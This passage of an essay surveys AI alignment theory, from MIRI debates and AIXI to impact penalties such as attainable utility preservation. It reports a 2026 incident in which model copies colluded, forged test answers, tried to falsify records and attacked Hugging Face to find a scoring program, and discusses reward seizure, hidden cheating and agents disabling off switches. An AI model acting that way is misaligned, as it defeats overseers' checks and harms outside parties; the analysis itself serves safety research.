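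Dewey estimated that a mature version of this research had about a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for the alternatives. Although he accepted much of the objection, he still wanted MIRI to have enough money to continue at roughly its existing size, partly because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect the work.

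Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, replied with an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. Soares feared that AI designers would make similar mistakes early on, and thought that basic theory would help them avoid these. He did not expect AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe. His example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that details matter only at the end of a project. But programmers learned how much harm the C convention could do largely from attacks on real programs.

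Dewey's doubts that the theory would apply have held up well, since developers did not use MIRI's formalisms to build today's language models. His preferred approach, training systems to reason in steps that people endorse, has had a more mixed history. He hoped that a very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of approved steps. Developers do use human feedback, but they also reinforce whatever reasoning leads to a high score on an automatic check.

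Other critics want theorists to put some of the details back. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* is about the fear that methods which keep today's AI well behaved will suddenly stop working as its abilities grow. It argues that the more researchers assume about future AI, the more they can prove or measure, but the more likely one of their assumptions is to be false. It treats the assumption that future systems will be like the language models of 2023 as too strong, and the assumption that they will be agents of some kind as too weak. It recommends assuming that they will be neural networks and looking for general facts about how such networks learn.

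Researchers in Max Tegmark's laboratory, for example, found evidence that networks learn abilities in separate pieces and tend to learn the most useful ones first. If this is generally true, a small and very powerful "core" of intelligence is unlikely to appear suddenly late in training, because the network would have learned it early. A general theory of agents could hardly reach that conclusion. One reader objects that well-behaved networks may eventually design successors that are not neural networks, and human values would have to survive that change too. This seems to be a real drawback of the approach, but a more distant problem than having no results.

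In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which already studied what happens inside real AI models, moved further towards practical work by setting out a "pragmatic vision". The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks in full. It now prefers to choose concrete safety problems, such as models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and to measure whether a method helps. Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI, responded that he wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise in advance. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from engineering. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, but he conceded that they might not let anyone know beforehand that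 the problem is solved. Practical work on real models may therefore prevent a disaster without giving much of the assurance that critics find missing from idealised theory.

By June 2026 most alignment researchers seemed to be working on existing systems, as the critics wanted. Nguyen and Barnett could name only a few groups working directly on the alignment of superintelligence, among them ARC and parts of Google DeepMind. One commenter calls this a significant overstatement and counts perhaps a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, most of it on existing systems, with lessons that are likely to remain important for stronger ones. Another says theory is in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits language models, which developers built without the fundamental insights that people once thought necessary.

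History has examples for both sides. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity mainly from theoretical principles. A defender of theory in the same discussion makes a stronger argument, that understanding helps people get something right on the first attempt. Someone who has never heard of germs might not think of boiling the can. Whether this matters for AI depends on how many attempts people will have.

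### Aeroplanes and demons

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, expects plenty of attempts. In 2026 he criticised *AI 2040*, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of ability, use the AI to research alignment and only then continue. His *AI Alignment is the Default* compares alignment to aviation safety. "There is no grand theory of why airplanes crash", he writes. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for deviations. Decker adds that nobody studies how to prevent flying saucer crashes, and that if someone invents flying saucers, engineers will make them safe by the same methods.

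Decker also cites the record of early alignment theory as evidence. He says that the people who wrote about AI risk in the 2000s identified the basic problem, an AI doing things people don't want, but got the technology completely wrong. They imagined a discrete program that was an agent in the way a person is, and apparently did not anticipate machine learning. As he puts it, "You can't align code that hasn't been written." He also thinks that developers make AI capable and aligned by the same methods, and that AI systems can monitor one another.

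The writer Scott Alexander answered with a story. Decker falls into a chasm and becomes the slave of demons who are strong but extremely slow and mostly less intelligent than he is. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and of each of his friends, give them all superhuman strength and let them into the realm that gives the demons their power. Decker asks how they will prevent a revolt. One demon says that beatings have always worked so far. Another rejects armchair theorising and plans to experiment with methods of control once the slaves are stronger than the demons. A third trusts slave traders' insurance premiums to keep the slaves in line. When Decker suggests that the slaves may be obeying only because they are weak, the third demon hits him for thinking it and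 believes this has solved the problem.

Alexander anticipates the reply that this treats AI as a person, when its errors are more like those of a machine. He points to an incident in the summer of 2026 that the evaluation group METR investigated. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of copies of its models on a test with 898 hacking problems, each copy on its own computer. In July about 1,200 of the copies set up a shared message board. Some of the problems were impossible, and the copies worked out how to forge the codes that counted as answers. One copy then warned the others that the scoring program would detect forged codes, because a paper about the test described such a check. OpenAI had never implemented it. The copies looked for ways to falsify their own records, and several hundred of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to find the scoring program's source code.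 Alexander contrasts this with aeroplanes in a wind tunnel, which do nothing similar.

Alexander also argues that punishing bad behaviour does not necessarily remove the motive for it. A child who is punished for stealing biscuits may learn that stealing is wrong, or may learn not to get caught. Developers reward models for passing tests, some of which are impossible, and penalise the cheating they catch. He thinks this teaches models to hide their cheating. At least one of the models in the incident had been through ordinary alignment training, which includes training against deception. He concludes that AI is somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and that anyone who proposes an easy method of alignment should ask whether it would work on them.

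Alexander acknowledges in a note that some research suggests bad behaviour learned on flawed tests does not spread readily to other situations, and that companies may well stop including impossible problems. Both points slightly weaken his case. Decker could describe the whole incident as a list of faults to patch: impossible questions, a gap in the barriers between computers, and a missing check. But a model that learns to evade one check may look for a way round the next, which metal fatigue cannot do. One of Decker's readers made a similar point about aviation. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 exploited the assumption that hijackers want to land and negotiate, and the response went far beyond replacing a faulty part.

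Decker also leaves out how much theory aviation uses. To help regulators decide how often to require inspections for metal fatigue, engineers calculate how fast a crack will grow under repeated loads, so that an inspector has a chance to find it before it becomes dangerous. This theory is modest, but it goes well beyond a list of past crashes. Strong institutions matter as well. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the American record over two decades as about one fatal accident for every 20 million flight hours, and mentions accident reports of nearly 200 pages. Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), agrees that people will pay for more safety as they use AI for more critical work, but thinks institutions adapt too slowly to rely on this alone.

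Even if Decker is right about theory, his argument hardly applies to the plan he was criticising. As one of his readers pointed out, *AI 2040* proposes pausing only once very capable systems exist, so that researchers can study them.

In November, Decker (2026) summarised his views in *Three Points About AI Safety*, and they are closer to Alexander's than the aeroplane analogy suggests. He writes that the likely danger is an AI that behaves like a cancer and evades other AI monitors long enough to cause a disaster, for instance with biological weapons. He wants companies to spend more on monitoring and to delay when a situation looks risky, and he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He and Alexander now seem to disagree mainly about whether people can learn to control such a system by practising on weaker ones.

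### When the first attempt has to work

Soares thinks laboratory testing will not be enough. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he asks the reader to imagine testing whether Bob would make a good dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI system that could really take power would be in a situation that no laboratory test had reproduced. Developers would have to rely on a theory to predict its behaviour there from its behaviour in the laboratory, and if the theory were wrong, they might not get the chance to correct it.

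Good theories can fail in such conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it would mislead an engineer who sent a probe to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

Byrnes reaches a similar view from engineering. Before working on AI safety, he was a physicist at a research firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Nobody could test the instrument there beforehand, yet it worked the first time. Byrnes explains that engineers manage this by knowing exactly what a device has to do and under what conditions, and by using models to predict its overall performance from the tolerances of its components. They then test it with heat, vacuum, vibration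 and radiation, and compare many measurements with the models' predictions, because a mismatch can reveal something they left out.

Byrnes's essay is a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who has called rejecting safety practices from other fields one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people have made. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave in each area of use. Byrnes thinks this cannot work for artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. If someone asked such a system to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did, nobody could specify its actions in advance, just as nobody in 1994 could have told Bezos how to run a cloud computing business. But Byrnes does not conclude that the other practices are optional. He thinks people will need an equally deep understanding of the system's motives, and admits he doesn't know how to get it.

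Byrnes uses an analogy with nuclear weapons to answer the objection that AI improves gradually, so each system will be only a little more dangerous than the last. If a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on up. Another reader suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate against certain kinds of attack. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track before driving it fast in cold rain.

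These are good arguments against relying on patches alone, but they don't show that idealised theory is the alternative. The Parker instrument worked because its builders understood it in great detail and had compared their models with thousands of measurements. A theory of ideal agents that has never predicted anything about a real model is surely among the least likely to be right at the first critical attempt. The best answer to Soares is that, if the first attempt has to work, people need more experience with real systems beforehand as well as better theory. A commenter on his essay makes the same point with the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamic knowledge was wrong, collected their own data, and solved the problem of control once they had a capable glider. The analogy is limited, because the brothers could survive a crash and try again.

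People can also try to make the first attempt less demanding. Soares recommends giving a powerful AI the smallest task that would suffice, since Newton's mechanics is adequate for putting a satellite into orbit. One of Byrnes's readers hopes that if 99.9 per cent of the AI systems in a data centre are trustworthy, the rest will be manageable, as a few dishonest employees are in a well-run institution. That would work only if the systems failed independently. Copies of one model may share a flaw, as Ariane 5's two reference units did. In the OpenAI incident, over 90 per cent of the agents then on the message board joined the attack.

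A simplified model can still help people prepare for the first attempt by identifying which difference between the test and the real situation matters. A town differs from a country in many ways, but Soares's example depends only on whether anybody can still remove Bob from power. Testers could therefore build a situation in which an AI system appears to be beyond anyone's control. They would then have to find out whether the system had realised that it was a test, which would require knowing a great deal about that particular system.

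## AIXI: an agent with unlimited computing power

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. It is one of the most extreme idealisations in the study of AI, with no hardware or training data, and no computer could run it. But the definition is complete, so theorists can prove how such an agent would behave instead of arguing about what a "very intelligent machine" might do.

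### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action in an unknown world, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It assumes only that some computer program could produce these observations and rewards from its actions, so it treats every possible program as a candidate description of the world. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed and gives each of the others a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is Solomonoff induction applied to a world that responds to actions.

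AIXI adds planning. In the notation of Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, its action at step *t* is:

arg max<sub>*a*ₜ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₜ*r*ₜ</sub> … max<sub>*a*ₜ₊ₘ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ</sub> [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ] × *W*

where *W* is the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₊ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ.

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the number of further steps the agent looks ahead. *U* is the reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer that runs a program on the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. *W* adds up the weights of all the programs that print the agent's actual past followed by one particular future, and the square bracket holds the total reward from now on in that future. Each Σ sums over the observations and rewards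 that might come next, and each "max" picks the agent's best action. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. As in Shannon's chess program, the calculation works backwards from the last step, but AIXI weights each possible outcome by its probability, whereas Shannon's program uses only the opponent's most damaging move.

A toy version needs only three programs, each describing a world where the agent faces a box with two buttons. Program A is 2 bits long, and in its world the left button gives 2 points and the right button gives none. Program B is 3 bits long, and in its world left gives 2 points and right gives 5. Program C is also 3 bits long, and in its world left gives none and right gives 2. The programs' weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the designers press left once to start the agent off and the box gives 2 points, C is ruled out. A still has twice the weight of B, so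 their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

If one press remains, the agent presses left, because left gives a certain reward of 2, while right gives 5 with probability 1/3, or about 1.7 on average. If two presses remain, pressing left twice gives 4. Pressing right first gives a total of 10 in B's world, where the agent presses right again, and 2 in A's world, where the agent gets nothing from the first press and switches to left. The average is (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 10), or about 4.7, so the agent tries the right button first. It explores without being told to, when the expected gain from the information exceeds the expected reward it gives up.

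AIXI does this with infinitely many programs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more reward on average across all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity, though another agent may do better in a particular world. AIXI also quickly learns to predict. If the shortest program for the true world has *K* bits, the expected total of AIXI's squared prediction errors is at most *K* ln 2, however long it runs, so the errors must approach zero. For a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 693.

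No computer can carry out the full calculation, even with unlimited time. Some programs run forever without printing their next output, and because of Turing's halting problem, no general method can identify all of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) therefore treats Solomonoff induction as an idealisation of learning in the limit of unbounded computation. Some algorithms get closer to AIXI the longer they run, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily.

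### Seizing the reward

In the formula, *r* is whatever number arrives at the agent's input. The designers may intend it to measure how well the agent cures diseases, but the formula contains nothing about diseases. If AIXI predicts that it can break into the computer that sends the rewards and set them to the maximum for the rest of its planning period, it will do so if it expects less reward from curing diseases.

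People knew long before AIXI that a student can steal the answer sheet. The formula shows that this kind of cheating doesn't require a bug or a lack of intelligence. The agent that is best at collecting reward will cheat whenever that yields more reward, so making the agent more intelligent does not help.

The closest match in real systems is the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which copies of a model targeted the scoring program instead of solving the problems, much as the theory suggests they would. But the theory describes an agent that maximises reward by definition, whereas these were language models whose training had reinforced whatever scored well. Some of their problems were also impossible to solve honestly, and nobody has shown that the models valued a high score for its own sake. The incident is therefore better evidence of what capable agents may do than of why they do it.

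### The anvil

AIXI also doesn't model itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing him. Every program that AIXI considers as a possible world takes AIXI's actions as input from outside. None of these programs contains AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

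This could be dangerous because the formula has a "max" at every future step, so AIXI plans on the assumption that it will go on choosing the best action whatever happens to it. If AIXI ran on a computer, it could predict what its camera would show after it dropped an anvil on that computer, but it could not represent the blow as damaging the process that chooses its later actions. It might learn from small injuries that rewards fall after certain actions, but an anvil would destroy the computer before AIXI could learn from the blow.

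Theorists had usually asserted such failures without proving them. Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove them for the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI and which uses Solomonoff induction to predict the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence. They showed that if an adversary picks the actions, the agent can fail to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it. But after a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to one, it learns any deterministic world. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose the actions that make it fail, so the repair may work better than the theorists who dismissed it thought.

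This warning has not come true in real systems. Language models learn from text that describes computers, AI companies and AI models, so they can readily predict what would happen if somebody deleted their files. In the OpenAI incident, copies looked for ways to falsify their own records, which requires treating those records as objects in the world. A model might still delete a program it depends on, but that would be an ordinary mistake about computers, which more training could correct. The anvil problem appears to come from a particular way of formalizing an agent that engineers never used.

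### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the weights depend on the reference machine *U*. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction in the long run. One general-purpose machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Many people assumed that the choice mattered about as little for AIXI.

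*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of machine can permanently change how the agent behaves. Suppose the box with two buttons could also be in a world H, where left pays 2 points but a single press of the right button stops all payments forever. On the original machine, the program for H might be so long that it has almost no weight. On another machine it could be 1 bit long, with A at 3 bits and B at 4. After the first press pays 2 points, the weights of H, A and B are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. With two presses left, trying the right button is worth only about 1.3 points, against 4 for pressing left twice. The agent presses left and gets 2 points. All three programs predicted this, so their relative weights stay the same and the agent presses left again. With these weights it will never try the right button, however many presses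 remain, even if the true world is B and the button would pay 5.

The general theorem is much stronger. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which AIXI sticks to that rule as long as it expects the rule to earn more than some tiny fraction of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because fear of a hell with no rewards keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary ideology. For example, an agent rewarded for predicting coin-like bits could keep getting only every third one right, which is worse than guessing. If the fraction is 1 per cent, the bad machine needs only a 7-bit prefix to imitate the ordinary one, so a requirement that reference machines imitate the ordinary one easily would not exclude it.

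Leike and Hutter, who invented AIXI, also showed that if the agent has a fixed lifetime, some choice of machine makes it indifferent between all possible actions. Hutter had earlier worked with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds. AIXI gets the top score by construction, but on a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as well. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its results depend on the choice of machine. Forcing the agent to explore removes some of this dependence, but the version they discuss has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very damaging or dangerous.

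This result matters to the dispute over details because Hutter had removed the hardware, the code and the training data, yet one arbitrary choice, that of the machine, could still decide everything the agent did. A defender can answer that the bad machines are contrived and that the theorem does not show that a sensible choice goes wrong, but there is no agreed definition of a sensible machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes an established Bayesian view on which any justification for inductive reasoning is relative to prior assumptions, so no prior is truly universal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* accepts a starting point of this kind and proves that one can then do better only by building in information about the data. In a real AI system, the network's design and its training data supply the equivalent assumptions. Genewein and colleagues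 suggest that the practical remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources, which would bring back details that AIXI leaves out.

### Deceivers among the programs

Nobody sets the trap in world H on purpose, but according to the malign universal prior argument, some programs might contain someone who does.

Very short programs can generate very complicated things. A program that encodes simple laws of physics and runs them forward might compute a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Suppose these beings work out that somebody is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and that the program that computes their universe is one of the hypotheses being considered. They could make the part of their universe that the program prints out match that person's data. Their program would then look like any other successful hypothesis until they changed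 one prediction to get something they wanted.

For this to work, their program needs about as much weight as the honest one. An honest program has to specify the physics of our universe and where in it the data come from, which may take many bits. The beings could work out which predictors were worth deceiving, so their program might be shorter. If it were 10 bits shorter, it would start with 1,024 times the weight, and past data could not reduce this lead because both programs fit the data equally well. The limit on total prediction error would not prevent harm either, because it restricts only the size of the errors, and one small error in the wrong place could do enormous damage.

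Nobody can calculate the two lengths, so this step is a guess. A more serious doubt is whether the argument applies to any system that people will build. Simulating a universe until life evolves takes a short program but an astronomical amount of computation, and only a predictor that ignores running time would give such a program full weight. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and this limit excludes the simulated civilisations. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as an approximation to universal prediction with bounded resources, so their description does not imply that the problem will appear as models grow. A real model may well behave honestly until it matters, but the reasons to fear that come from how developers train it and do not depend on the universal prior.

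### A version that ran

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation to AIXI by replacing both halves of the formula. Their agent considers decision trees rather than all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, up to 96 in their tests, and simpler trees get more weight. The agent also samples possible futures rather than examining them all. It samples between 250 and 25,000 for each move, depending on the task, and spends most of its effort on the promising ones.

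The agent started each task without knowing the rules. In one, it faced two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. It lost 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earned 10 for finding the gold. It could also listen, which lost it 1 point and located the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time. The agent played this almost perfectly after 25,000 steps, with about ten seconds of computing per move. It also learned two small mazes, a grid, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a version of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. In a poker game with three cards, it needed 5 million steps to win about 1/18 of a chip per round, the most anyone can win against a perfect opponent. The hardest task was a version of Pac-Man in which it could not see the whole maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase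 the ghosts after eating a power pill.

These results show that an incomputable definition can lead to a working design. But the designers had to make the agent sometimes act at random, because AIXI's own way of deciding when to explore requires planning further ahead than the agent could manage. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Legg, say that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive, and that Universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They also draw on work from 2024 suggesting that training a large network to predict sequences could in principle reach the universal limit. This explains why pretraining works only after the fact, since nobody derived pretraining from AIXI.

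### Agents inside their own worlds

Recent theory has concentrated on treating the agent as part of its world. Much of it uses reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that predicts a program's output, even if the program uses the same device. If a program is written to look up its own predicted output and then do the opposite, the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. An agent with such an oracle can consider possible worlds that contain itself and equally powerful agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies this to a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter point out that an ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle better and better over time, so this agent is closer to being computable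 than the original AIXI.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the agent predict its own actions and the rest of the world together. This changes what the agent does when, for example, two copies of it must each choose whether to cooperate. Each copy gains by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world refuses, while one that predicts itself as part of the world can expect its copy to choose as it does, and so cooperates. This might matter when companies run thousands of copies of one model. The copies in the OpenAI incident cooperated by writing to one another, so their cooperation is not evidence for the theory.

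Embedding the agent does not remove its dependence on the reference machine, and may make it worse. An embedded agent can treat a mere departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that if such an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, some choice of reference machine will prevent it, in a certain world, from ever settling on the behaviour that is best by its own standards, even though that world is among its hypotheses. This disproved an earlier conjecture that only exotic sets of hypotheses could cause this failure.

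*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also brings the theory closer to practice. AIXI and its relatives plan with a model of the world, while most practical reinforcement learning directly estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kim and Lee define an agent that makes such direct estimates and prove that in the long run it comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable reward. The proof assumes that the agent's candidate hypotheses about its own future rewards include the correct one, and that the agent keeps trying random actions. Meulemans and colleagues warn that such exploration can wreck an agent without violating a long-run guarantee, because every policy is optimal once the agent's actions no longer make any difference. They also expect any practical approximation of their own agents to break the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among the candidates.

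No guarantee about AIXI therefore applies yet to a machine that people use. AIXI's design has been implemented, but only for small games and with both halves of the formula replaced. The warning about seized rewards has been partly borne out, but the ones about anvils and deceitful programs so far have not. AIXI's vocabulary has transferred most easily. In a 2026 report, Google DeepMind researchers still used AIXI to define the upper limit of machine intelligence. They also wrote that practical superintelligence may arrive before anyone has connected the theory to the systems that companies build.

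## Side effects and power-seeking: two theories built on small decision problems

Hutter's theory assumes unlimited computing power. In 2018 Alex Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, made the same assumption while working on how to prevent side effects, and found that it did not help. Side effects are the damage an agent does to things that its reward leaves out. A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and designers cannot list everything it might break.

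Even a complete list would not have been enough, Turner recalls in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, because the machine would also have to determine which effects it was responsible for. If it counted every broken vase, it would try to stop people from breaking theirs. If it counted only some, it might blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that did not count. Turner imagined having unlimited computing power, then a perfect model of the world, and was still confused. He then supposed that somebody had written down exactly what people value, and realised that, in that case, a harmful impact is a loss of the ability to achieve what people value. Since nobody has written that down, he tried penalising any change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, whatever they were.

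### A penalty for changing what is possible

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this idea into a method, usually shortened to AUP. In its simplest version, the agent maximises this reward instead of the one its designers wrote:

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ / *n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

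*R*(*s*, *a*) is the designers' reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designers also supply *n* other goals, which can be random. *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the attainable value of goal *i*, meaning the reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. (The 2019 version divides by the total attainable value of the other goals instead of by *n*, so that the size of the random rewards does not matter.)

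Suppose a box stands between the agent and its destination. The agent can shove the box into a corner, from which nobody can remove it, or take a longer path around it. The three other goals are to have the box by the door, to have it by the window, and to stand at the far wall. The shove lowers the attainable value of each of the first two from 0.9 to 0 and does not affect the third, so the average change is 0.6. The longer path changes the values by only 0.02 on average. Reaching the destination is worth 1 if the agent shoves the box and 0.95 if it takes the longer path, because later rewards count for less.

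Without a penalty, the agent shoves the box. With λ at 0.5, the shove is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and the longer path is worth 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.94, so the agent takes the longer path, although nobody has told it that the box matters. With λ at 0.05, the shove is worth 0.97 and the longer path 0.949, so the agent shoves the box into the corner. The designers need a λ above about 0.09, but they can calculate this threshold only if they already know how much damage the shove does.

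Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet that was on its way to a person. The full version used 30 random goals and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The researchers also changed one design choice at a time:

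| Version of the agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalises only losses of ability | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
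| Learns without planning ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The off-switch test shows why the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent does nothing, it is shut down and can achieve no goals. Disabling the switch therefore increases its abilities, and an agent penalised only for losses disables it. An agent that compared the present with a world in which it had never acted failed the vase test. The vase is broken in that world, so after collecting its reward the agent put the vase back on the belt to make the present more like that world.

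All of these versions rest on the same idea, and each change to the full version made the agent fail at least one test. Most of the levels were also set up to end when the agent reached its destination. Ending the level removed the value of every other goal at once, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

### A larger test

These grids have dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley built a much harder test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others, and along the way it can destroy fragile green patterns without affecting its score. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that methods such as AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

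Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made the attempt six months later. SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for an agent to learn 30 random goals defined over all of them. The researchers let the agent wander for 100,000 steps while a small network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. They used only one other goal, making that number large, which has no obvious connection with green cells.

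On the easiest building task, AUP caused 28 per cent as many side effects as an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, and it earned slightly more reward. When new cells also appeared at random, it caused 39 per cent as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned 11 per cent more reward. With more green patterns in the way, it caused 63 per cent as many and earned less reward, and on a task of removing red cells it caused 75 per cent as many. On these last two tasks, a crude penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP but also reduced reward more. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward.

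This is a success, though an uneven one, for a formula that came out of a thought experiment about perfectly known human values. In separate runs on the easiest task, the same default settings left just over half the side effects. Four or eight goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the result on the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

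### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

The penalty compares every action with doing nothing, a comparison that makes sense only if doing nothing is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

Comparing an action with doing nothing can also go wrong in a household task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for opening the door, because opening it and then doing nothing would break the vase. It receives this penalty whether or not it plans to close the door behind it. Once the agent is outside,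 the comparison starts again from the open door. Doing nothing would now break the vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner added that closing the door could even be penalized, because saving the vase changes what would otherwise happen.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted. In that world the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But the same comparison made the gridworld agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner, described an extreme case in which a machine cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed. One proposed repair is to keep rewarding the agent as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, since it would lose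 the reward.

People can easily tell these cases apart. Closing the door undoes an unwanted result of a step towards the goal, while putting the vase back undoes the goal itself. But telling them apart requires some knowledge of what people want, and AUP was attractive because it needed almost none. Turner thought ad hoc rules could probably handle such cases in practice, but he did not expect any of the available rules to solve the problem in general.

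More capable agents face a further difficulty that never arises for an agent on a small grid. In a chaotic world, a single step may eventually change the weather, and Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with excellent foresight would see enormous consequences in everything it did. With a large λ it would do nothing, and with a small one it might cause real damage, because the penalty does not distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the wind.

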